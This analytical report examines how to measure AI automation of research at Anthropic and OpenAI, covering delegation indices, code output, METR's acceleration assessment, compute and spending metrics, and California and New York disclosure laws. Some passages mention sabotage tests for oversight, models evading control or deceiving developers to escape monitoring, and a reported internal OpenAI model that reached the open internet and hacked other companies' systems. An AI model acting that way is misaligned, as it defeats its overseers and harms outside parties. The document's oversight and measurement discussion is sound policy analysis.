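Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures delegation more directly, using Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Its headline figure is the share of research and development at AL4, where Claude "leads" and a person supervises. That share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent, was at AL3 or AL4. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

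Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate the contribution of a closely related model. The records could mislead even an impartial rater, because agents document everything they do, while researchers may never write down some of their best ideas. An easy test for both problems would be to have people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

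A "share of work" depends on how each task is weighted as well as how it is rated. If a lab completes 80 bug fixes of one hour each and 20 experiments of 16 hours each, and Claude leads 26 of the bug fixes and nothing else, then Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks but only 6.5 percent of the 400 hours. Weighting by hours also has a drawback, because a task takes people less time when Claude leads it and so counts for less in the total.

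Like adoption rates, the index depends on a threshold. If all the work that reached AL4 came from AL3, the average level rose by only about a quarter of a point on a scale of five. A modest improvement in Claude could have that effect if a lot of work was already just below the threshold. Still, an increase from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is probably too large to be rating error, provided that Anthropic used the same raters and rules for both months.

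Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. That claim goes further than the index, because a lab could hand a quarter of its work to Claude and still develop models no faster if its staff spent the time they saved checking Claude's output.

### Eight times as much code

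The most quoted measure of output is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. For Google, Chan and colleagues cite an Alphabet figure of 50 percent of new code. The two figures aren't comparable because Google also writes code for maps, advertising and email, most of which has nothing to do with AI research.

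The share of code written by AI can't show whether a company is producing more. If people write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount, the AI share is 80 percent and total code is five times what it was. If AI instead takes over four-fifths of the work people were doing and total code stays the same, the share is also 80 percent.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using this figure and standard economic assumptions, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents alone must have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

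A formula that economists often use for production shows how much depends on the assumption about quality:

research output = (useful code)^*s* × (other work)^(1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the weight of coding in research, and other work is everything else, from choosing ideas to interpreting results. If other work stays the same, the gain depends on *s* and on how much of the eightfold increase is useful.

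| Increase in useful code | Research output if *s* is one-third | Research output if *s* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times (all the extra code is as good as before) | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that engineers would become less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. *My picture of the present in AI*, also written from outside the labs, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and by about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring. Both figures are informed guesses, and the second estimate predates the announcement of Mythos Preview.

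More code also creates more work for reviewers. Human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than lines of code. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The count is also higher for a researcher who tries ten variants because an agent makes it easy than for one who thinks for an afternoon and tries only the right variant.

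OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to keep up with these measures, because the least automatable tasks take up more and more of researchers' effort and compute may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. The company concludes that its data fit an impression many of its staff share, that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That impression may well be correct, but the data supporting it measure use and output rather than research progress.

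### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

The forum post *Four views of AI automation* argues that the lab is the right level for measuring acceleration. A single researcher's gains rarely feed back into that researcher's own speed, and economy-wide statistics depend largely on capabilities that do not directly help AI research. The post found no public lab-level studies, but METR has since carried one out.

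Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw data on training and compute, scores of unreleased models, and interviews with employees. They estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

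The main number for this speed-up comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published lower estimates in its system cards, the technical and safety reports that accompany new models. The Opus 5.5 card in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the newsletter writer thezvi, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave about 1.7.

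METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to its inclusion of new, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. These models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, though thezvi concedes that one could still argue this from public models alone. Meanwhile, the best score among released models on Epoch AI's own index stayed on its linear trend, so an outsider who could see only those scores would have missed whatever METR saw.

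Secrecy may not fully explain why Anthropic's line is steeper than the straight line. Epoch AI follows the best model from any lab, while METR followed one company, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier until it catches up. If Anthropic had been 6 points behind in October 2025 and had drawn level a year later, while the frontier advanced by 14 points, Anthropic would have gained 20 points, or 1.4 times as many as the frontier. OpenAI set most of the records on Epoch AI's index up to June 2026, so some catching up is plausible. This would still be a real acceleration at Anthropic, but it would end once the company reached the frontier.

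METR also cautions that the index may overstate improvement on other tasks, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

The choice of baseline matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires progress in overall capabilities to be, or look set to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research, rather than extra compute or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause. In the filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take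 part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The data can't settle this because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above 2. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest earlier period. If the index rose by 12 points a year in an ordinary period and 15 in the fastest, a pace of 24 points a year is twice the first but only 1.6 times the second.

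### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Faster progress isn't necessarily caused by AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which answers one of the better sceptical arguments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had warned that a strong result on agentic tasks might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that labs couldn't sustain. He also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

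METR estimates that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and the pace without it would have been 1.2. That would mean AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80 percent and METR's outer estimates of 1.3 and 3 for the overall pace, the factor ranges from about 1.2 to 2.1.

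Anthropic's employees reported far higher gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. It also noted that METR's own previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind.

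Amdahl's law applies here too. Someone who becomes 12 times faster at a task that took 40 percent of the working week finishes the whole week's work only about 1.6 times as fast.

A twofold speed-up in research does not require agents that can do research alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The failures in Narayanan and Kapoor's experiment are therefore evidence against automated researchers, but little evidence against a twofold speed-up with people in charge.

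A lab's research can speed up without continuing to accelerate. A lab that doubles its speed and stays there makes two years of progress, at its old pace, every year. In a feedback loop, each better model raises the speed again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. One year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

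Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities is a reason to be cautious about what such a loop would achieve. If progress in narrow capabilities accelerated, an index built from easily checked tasks would probably rise much faster, even if the models improved no faster at everything else.

### The same months in the adoption data

The BTOS adoption rate rose by about five percentage points between early April and early October. Over roughly the same period, agent runtime at OpenAI rose from less than human labour to three times human labour, and the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points. The two percentage-point increases can't be compared directly, because the BTOS rate is a share of firms and the Anthropic figure is a share of research tasks.

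The adoption rate and the labs' internal figures may both have risen because labs began selling better agents during the year. But the adoption rate would then have risen even if the labs had banned their own researchers from using agents, so it cannot substitute for the internal figures.

Some of the internal figures are stronger evidence about research speed than others. Heavy agent use was likely in 2026 whether or not research had sped up. Suppose, then, that OpenAI's figures had an 80 percent chance of appearing if research had sped up and a 50 percent chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises a 20 percent belief in acceleration to 29 percent. An assessment like METR's should be much less likely without a real acceleration, so it deserves a higher ratio, though a reader who suspects that Anthropic influenced the result should discount it.

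Labs' reports warrant some suspicion because labs choose what to measure and when to publish, and they have motives both to overstate and to understate their progress. Fast progress impresses investors, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. But reporting a twofold acceleration could trigger a company's own safety commitments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.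 He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

Conclusions drawn from the private data can depend on who interprets it. In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

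Published evidence shows that agents do a large and fast-growing amount of work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly under human direction. Research at Anthropic has probably accelerated, with AI as the main cause, but by how much is uncertain. Toner and colleagues had recommended collecting indicators of research automation more systematically. The two labs' reports are a start, but they share few definitions beyond Epoch AI's task list and scale. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so for OpenAI, outsiders must rely on the company's figures on use and output and its staff's impression that research is going faster.

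## Compute allocation, spending and staffing as measures of research automation

The way a lab divides its chips, money and staff is better evidence that it depends on its agents than a large number of agent hours, because a chip that runs a research agent can't serve a customer or train a model at the same time. Labs also need to record most of these allocations to plan ahead and pay their bills.

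Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking research automation and its effects, in four groups according to how a lab would collect them.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams on such tasks; tests of whether oversight catches a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute efficiency |
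| Survey-based | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research |
| Organisational | Headcount and the spread of researchers' performance; distribution of compute; capital share of research spending; AI permission lists |

Many of these metrics mainly measure oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. The four organisational metrics, researchers' time, staff views and compute efficiency are the most likely to reveal automation before a model's release. Chan and colleagues don't expect any single metric to track automation perfectly and recommend reading several together.

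### Where a lab's chips go

A lab's final training runs produce the models it may release. Its experiments test ideas, usually on a smaller scale, before it commits to such a run. Internal inference means running trained models for the lab's own purposes, including as research agents. Much of the remaining compute serves customers.

Final training runs can account for a small share of an AI lab's compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI relied on press reports that put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. OpenAI owned very little AI hardware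 at the time, so its cloud spending covered essentially all its compute.

Those figures are now out of date. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. It also reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Neither figure shows how much compute OpenAI's own agents use.

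A more recent split comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware took the figures below from it and estimated the last two rows itself.

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, including infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
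| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Compute for research and internal use grew almost fivefold, and its share of the total rose from about half to about two-thirds. Either automation or larger training runs could have caused this, and the last row combines the two. A shortage of chips may also have held down the share that went to customers. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it could supply.

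### Internal inference

Chan and colleagues propose that labs report internal inference separately from training, experiments, evaluation and customer use. If AI took over more of the research, internal inference should take a larger share of compute. It should also rise relative to customer inference, which helps distinguish automation from business growth. A lab whose business doubles may well double both kinds of inference, but growth alone wouldn't explain a tenfold increase in internal inference if customer inference rose by only half.

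This share can also change for other reasons. It can rise if customers leave and staff use the spare chips for agents. It can also rise when a lab generates practice data for the next model, which takes a lot of inference even if people design all the research. It can fall if a more efficient model does more of the research with less compute.

A lab that feared government intervention might want to understate its automation, and the compute categories would give it some room to do so. Reinforcement learning uses inference for training, since the model has to produce many answers before it can learn from them, and the lab could count its research agents' compute in the same category. It could also report operations instead of chip-hours, because chips often complete fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they train a model. If they complete half as many, agents that use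 25 percent of a lab's chip-hours account for only about 14 percent of its operations.

Chan and colleagues suggest using automatic classifiers to tag each computing job and sort the logs of internal agents. Labs would still need common definitions, because a classifier only applies the categories its designers choose.

### How quickly compute can move

Figures OpenAI published in September show how fast a lab can reassign its chips. After its cyber warning about Astra on 7 August, the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the allocation of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

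These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs before the restrictions. Of every 100 GPUs, they lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so the total fell by about 2 percent. The shift would have been almost invisible in the total, but anyone who saw only Astra's share might have thought that research had collapsed.

The data cover only reinforcement-learning work, so they show compute moving between groups of models, not from customers to research agents. OpenAI's compute was also less flexible in July, when the company shut down its training service after the Hugging Face incident and then restored it with new restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the August figures measure what a safety restriction achieves inside a company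 that wanted it to work.

If a lab can move this much compute in a week, it can also change its allocation for a reporting date. It could pause its research agents that week and give their chips to an experiment that was already waiting. A quarterly average would be much harder to manipulate, because the lab would have to pause its agents for long enough to hurt its own research.

### Capital share

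The capital share compares what a lab spends on machines with everything it spends on research:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI systems take over research work from people, compute should make up a larger share of a lab's research spending, relative to labour and other costs. That share also rises if the lab starts a bigger training run, wastes compute or pays more for the same chips. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. If that compute cost 25 percent more than usual, $1 billion of the $5 billion bought no additional computing.

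A lab could change its reported capital share by redefining labour costs. Suppose it spends $60 million on research compute, $20 million on researchers' salaries and $20 million on stock grants for the same researchers. Its capital share is 60 percent if it counts the stock grants as labour costs and 75 percent if it leaves them out.

The $9 billion projected for OpenAI's research compute in 2025 would be about 47 percent of the $19.18 billion that TechSpot reported as the company's total research and development spending. This percentage is very rough because it compares a projection from one source with an accounting total from another.

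The ratio of compute to a company's total costs is easier to calculate but can be badly misleading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives Anthropic's operating loss as $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026. Adding these losses to revenue gives total operating costs of about $3.3 billion and $17.0 billion. Compute fell from about 71 percent of costs to 53 percent, partly because sales and marketing costs rose 16-fold. Yet METR's assessment suggests AI was speeding up Anthropic's research during this period. The capital share is useful as a measure of research only if it leaves out costs such as sales and marketing.

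### What researchers do with their week

Chan and colleagues propose software that would sort the activity on researchers' screens into categories. As automation increases, researchers should spend less time writing code and running experiments, and more time instructing AI systems and checking their output. This measures the work more directly than spending does, but more time with AI isn't always a sign of progress, because researchers also spend longer correcting a bad model. If agents later became reliable enough to need little checking, the hours spent on them could fall while automation continued to rise.

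The software would miss a good idea somebody had on a walk, and it can't measure how tiring it is to review code that nobody on the team wrote. A change in the lab's priorities could alter how researchers spend their time. A lab could also influence the result by deciding what counts as "reviewing AI output", and staff who know the software is running may behave differently.

### Headcount and pay

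Automation may not shrink research teams for years. As long as some steps need people, AI can make those people more valuable, and a lab may hire more of them. Headcount also depends on funding, the job market and changes of strategy. A lab that wanted to look more automated could replace employees with contractors or move them into product teams, which Chan and colleagues exclude from the count.

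The mix of staff may be more revealing. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for a lab that lays off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists, because such a lab may expect to automate engineering soon. But if automation moves quickly, people could lose their role in the research well before the lab changes its staffing.

Chan and colleagues would also track how much performance varies among researchers, using measures such as salaries, completed goals and individual compute budgets. A widening gap could mean that people who use AI well are pulling ahead of their colleagues. All these measures are flawed. A large compute budget may reflect seniority, and a researcher can have little to show for a long time before making a breakthrough.

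thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September, with over $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous 12 months. That is a remarkable figure for a business, but it counts salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers and depends on demand for Claude. Revenue per employee would rise if customers bought more of last year's model, even if the research had not changed at all.

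### Staff surveys and permission lists

Surveys are cheap and can cover things that accounts leave out. A lab could ask its researchers how many hours AI saves them on each kind of task, or whether AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. It could also compare the answers of safety teams with those of teams that train models, to see which kind of research AI is helping more.

Survey answers can be wrong in either direction. Researchers may exaggerate the value of a new tool because it is exciting, then understate it a year later because they are used to it. If AI takes over a task completely, they may stop mentioning the time it saves because they no longer think of the task as part of their job. A lab can also skew the results by choosing the questions and respondents, or by publishing only the surveys it likes. These are good reasons to be as cautious as METR was about Anthropic's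 Slack polls.

An AI permission list records which actions AI systems may take and what approval each one needs. These might include changing the code of a live product, starting a training run or opening sensitive data. A lab that trusts AI with more of its research would probably let it take more of these actions without approval. But a list can also become more permissive because managers have become careless, or stricter because of a security scare. OpenAI's August restrictions made Astra harder to use, but they don't show that agents were doing less of the company's research overall.

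A lab can also follow its written rules with little actual oversight. If a lab requires a person to approve every change that an agent makes, and one engineer approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day, each change gets at most 72 seconds on average. A permission list is therefore more informative alongside data on how long people spend on approvals and how often they reject changes.

### Compute efficiency

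Compute efficiency measures the results of research, while the other measures describe research inputs or how a lab organises its work. It is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a score that took 100 units of compute last year takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled. A lab can measure this on models it hasn't released. According to Toner and colleagues, some companies have begun to track a version based on training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data.

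If automation produced better training methods faster, the yearly gain in efficiency should keep growing. Better data or a good human idea could also raise it for a time. A larger compute budget can also make an existing method look better. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A lab could therefore measure a bigger gain just by scaling up a method it already knew.

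Efficiency at a fixed score does not measure the best score a lab can reach. The compute needed to score 50 percent on a test could fall sharply while the best models stay at 75 percent. A lab could also exaggerate its progress by training on questions similar to those in the test, or by training a small model on a large model's answers and not counting the large model's compute.

### An invented lab over two years

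Suppose a lab raises its compute budget from $1 billion to $2 billion, internal inference rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, and the capital share rises too.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $150 million (15%) | $300 million (15%) |
| Experiments | $400 million (40%) | $600 million (30%) |
| Internal inference | $50 million (5%) | $500 million (25%) |
| Customers | $400 million (40%) | $600 million (30%) |
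| Research staff and other research costs | $400 million | $600 million |
| Capital share of research spending | 60% | 70% |

In the first year, the lab spends $1 billion on research, including $600 million on compute. In the second, it spends $2 billion, including $1.4 billion on compute.

Two-thirds of the rise in the capital share comes from a compute budget that grew faster than the payroll, rather than from agents. If the lab had doubled its compute budget but divided it as before, research compute would have cost $1.2 billion and the capital share would still have reached 67 percent. Internal inference would have stayed at 5 percent of compute, so its rise to 25 percent is a better sign of automation than the rise in the capital share.

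The increase in spending from $50 million to $500 million still doesn't prove that the lab has automated research. If the price of a chip-hour halved between the two years, the lab bought 20 times as many hours of internal inference, and staff might use them to let agents retry failed tasks all night or summarise every meeting. The lab would need other measurements, such as those in the next table, to distinguish such uses from automated research.

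| Further reading | AI does more of the research | Chips are merely cheaper or more plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time spent writing code | Falls from 40% to 15% | Stays near 40% |
| Experiment compute used on experiments that AI designed | Rises from 2% to 30% | Stays near 2% |
| Day-long agent tasks that need human help | Far fewer | About as many |
| Experiments that agents may start without approval | Larger ones than before | No change |
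| Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Rises from 3 times to 5 times, if research also speeds up | Stays near 3 times |

A fall in the price of chips doesn't rule out automation, because cheaper chips may have made the agents affordable. If the price fell and the other readings matched the middle column, automation probably happened too.

Measures of how much work AI does and how fast efficiency improves may also disagree. If agents write the code and design many of the experiments but efficiency improves no faster than before, AI has taken over tasks without speeding up the research as a whole. Experiments may still have to wait for chips, or for a senior researcher to decide what to do next. If efficiency improves faster but researchers work as they did before, the cause is more likely to be a good human idea or larger training runs than automation.

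Likelihood ratios show how strongly several measures together support the conclusion that AI has automated much of a lab's research. Suppose a rise in internal inference from 5 to 25 percent is three times as likely if this has happened as if it hasn't. A reader who thought automation had a 20 percent chance of being true should now give it 43 percent. If, among labs with heavy internal inference, the change in researchers' time is four times as likely with automation as without it, the probability rises to 75 percent. The capital share would add very little evidence, because much of its movement comes from the same increase in compute.

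Even a complete set of measurements could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last task that needs people, such as setting the overall direction, could speed up progress dramatically while barely affecting the metrics. In the invented lab, internal inference might rise only from 25 to 27 percent.

### What outsiders can find out

By December 2026, only one of the two labs that had published detailed measures of their research automation had also published a prospectus. The other, OpenAI, has filed confidentially for a listing but postponed it until 2027. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public and that the Financial Times verified them. The accounts put OpenAI's costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. That payment roughly matches the 2025 compute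 budget of about $17 billion that Epoch AI's figures imply, though some of it may have been for other things.

Company filings are more dependable than leaks because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. But their categories suit investors, who want to know whether serving customers is profitable. Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how much goes to training, research and customers.

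Spending also reacts slowly. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the cost when the machines become available, so its compute bill for late 2026 depends partly on what managers expected in 2025. If the company found this month that agents could run half its experiments, it would first reassign the chips it already had, which would not change its total spending.

The prospectus provides some evidence of what Anthropic intends. On thezvi's reading, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. Investors could reasonably expect internal inference to grow, but the plan isn't evidence that recursive self-improvement has already worked.

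Data centres are easier to observe than financial accounts, since large buildings and power connections are hard to hide. However, the owner of a site may not be the one using it. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Even when the user is known, electricity consumption reveals little about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of 2 to 3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips out of about 20 million. If a lab with 2.5 million chips raised the share used for internal inference from 5 to 25 percent, half a million chips would switch to new work in the same data centres.

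Job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles can help estimate how many researchers a lab has and which skills it wants. They are poor evidence of automation for the same reasons that headcount is, and an advertisement may also stay online after the job is filled. Fewer openings for junior engineers could mean that agents now do that work, or that the lab hired enough junior engineers last year.

Chan and colleagues recommend that outside researchers start with headcount and the distribution of compute, because public sources allow rough estimates of both. Those estimates can rule out some possibilities. For example, a lab with 10,000 chips can't be running a million large agents at once. But neither estimate can separate internal inference from training, so outsiders need the lab's own records to learn how much compute its agents use.

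### A second list of indicators

Toner and colleagues drew up a similar list of indicators after their workshop and marked which seemed especially valuable and which especially easy to collect. The list covers broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for research tasks, and signs from inside AI companies.

Benchmarks could test models at successive levels of research work: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and leading a research programme. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They suggest tracking how quickly models improve at the lower levels, because success at the top may give little warning before full automation.

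Among the signs from inside companies, they mark measurements of research progress and researchers' impressions as both valuable and easy to collect. They mark the size and difficulty of the tasks that people delegate to AI as valuable but not especially easy to collect. They give neither mark to the distribution of research spending or to patterns of employment, although Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively straightforward for a company to track.

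The example of the invented lab supports Toner and colleagues' doubts about spending totals, since most of the change in the lab's capital share came from a larger compute budget. It also suggests that they undervalue the internal division of compute, which gave a much clearer signal. Their preference for researchers' impressions looks weaker now than it did in July 2025, because Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity have since far exceeded METR's estimate for the company.

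The two lists agree on a good deal, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Toner and Owen took part in a workshop and survey that informed Chan and colleagues' paper, and both papers use Owen's interviews to describe AI research.

Toner and colleagues also list the gap between the models a lab uses internally and those it has released, and mark this metric as easy to collect. Chan and colleagues have no such metric, but it would complement their compute figures. A lab that reported using 25 percent of its compute for internal inference could add how much of that inference ran on unreleased models. Outsiders would then know whether they could test the model that the lab's agents were using for research.

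## Disclosures to governments and access for outside evaluators

A lab that has pulled ahead has little reason to publish how much of its research runs on an unreleased model. A government can require it to report this, and since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover some use of models inside the companies that build them. The European Union's rules probably do too. Legislators wrote these rules to prevent disasters, not to track the pace of research, and that purpose largely determines what a lab has to report.

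Suppose a lab's researchers get a new model in January, and by the end of March their research is moving three times as fast. The lab doesn't plan to release the model, and its safety staff have assessed the risks of using it in-house as low. Would the lab have to tell anyone about the speedup?

### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

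These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It must explain how the lab reviews that risk before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how the lab handles the risk that a model used internally will get around its overseers. The framework covers procedures, so a lab can comply without mentioning the new model.

A lab also has to publish a transparency report on each new model, but only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A lab can invite outside testers without having to publish a report, which removes one reason to keep them out. The lab in the example doesn't yet have to publish a report on its new model.

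Every three months, labs must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They can set a different "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal through which labs submit the summaries. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and restricts them to officials with a specific need to know. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law requires no such report on the summaries.

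Whether a summary would mention the tripling depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. Faster research isn't on the list, though a careful lab might still mention it because a model that does more of the work has more chances to evade control. Anthropic's August risk report did include a section on automated research. But a lab that assessed its model for these dangers, found little risk and summarised that finding would probably have complied.

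The rules on incidents don't help either, because they don't require labs to report good progress. Labs have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and in most cases that means someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, concludes that even when an internal OpenAI model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems, neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose it.

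The bill's opening findings give a wider purpose, mentioning a need "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research". None of the reporting duties that follow would do this.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A court can impose at most $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026.

### New York's registration form and Illinois's auditors

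The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It copies most of California's SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the confidential summaries. Labs must send these summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. They must report incidents within 72 hours. The office may share the summaries with other parts of government. SB 53 expressly allows such sharing for incident reports and employees' disclosures, but doesn't mention the summaries.

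New York's law also creates a register of large developers, which can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The act lists company names, addresses, owners and contacts, none of which would change if a lab's research tripled in speed. However, it also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". If the office used this power to ask what share of a lab's compute runs its own research agents, a large jump could oblige the lab to file again. A lab would no doubt argue that the clause covers only details like those on the list, and it might win. Still, the disclosure statement is the closest thing in the three state laws to an existing way to collect this figure.

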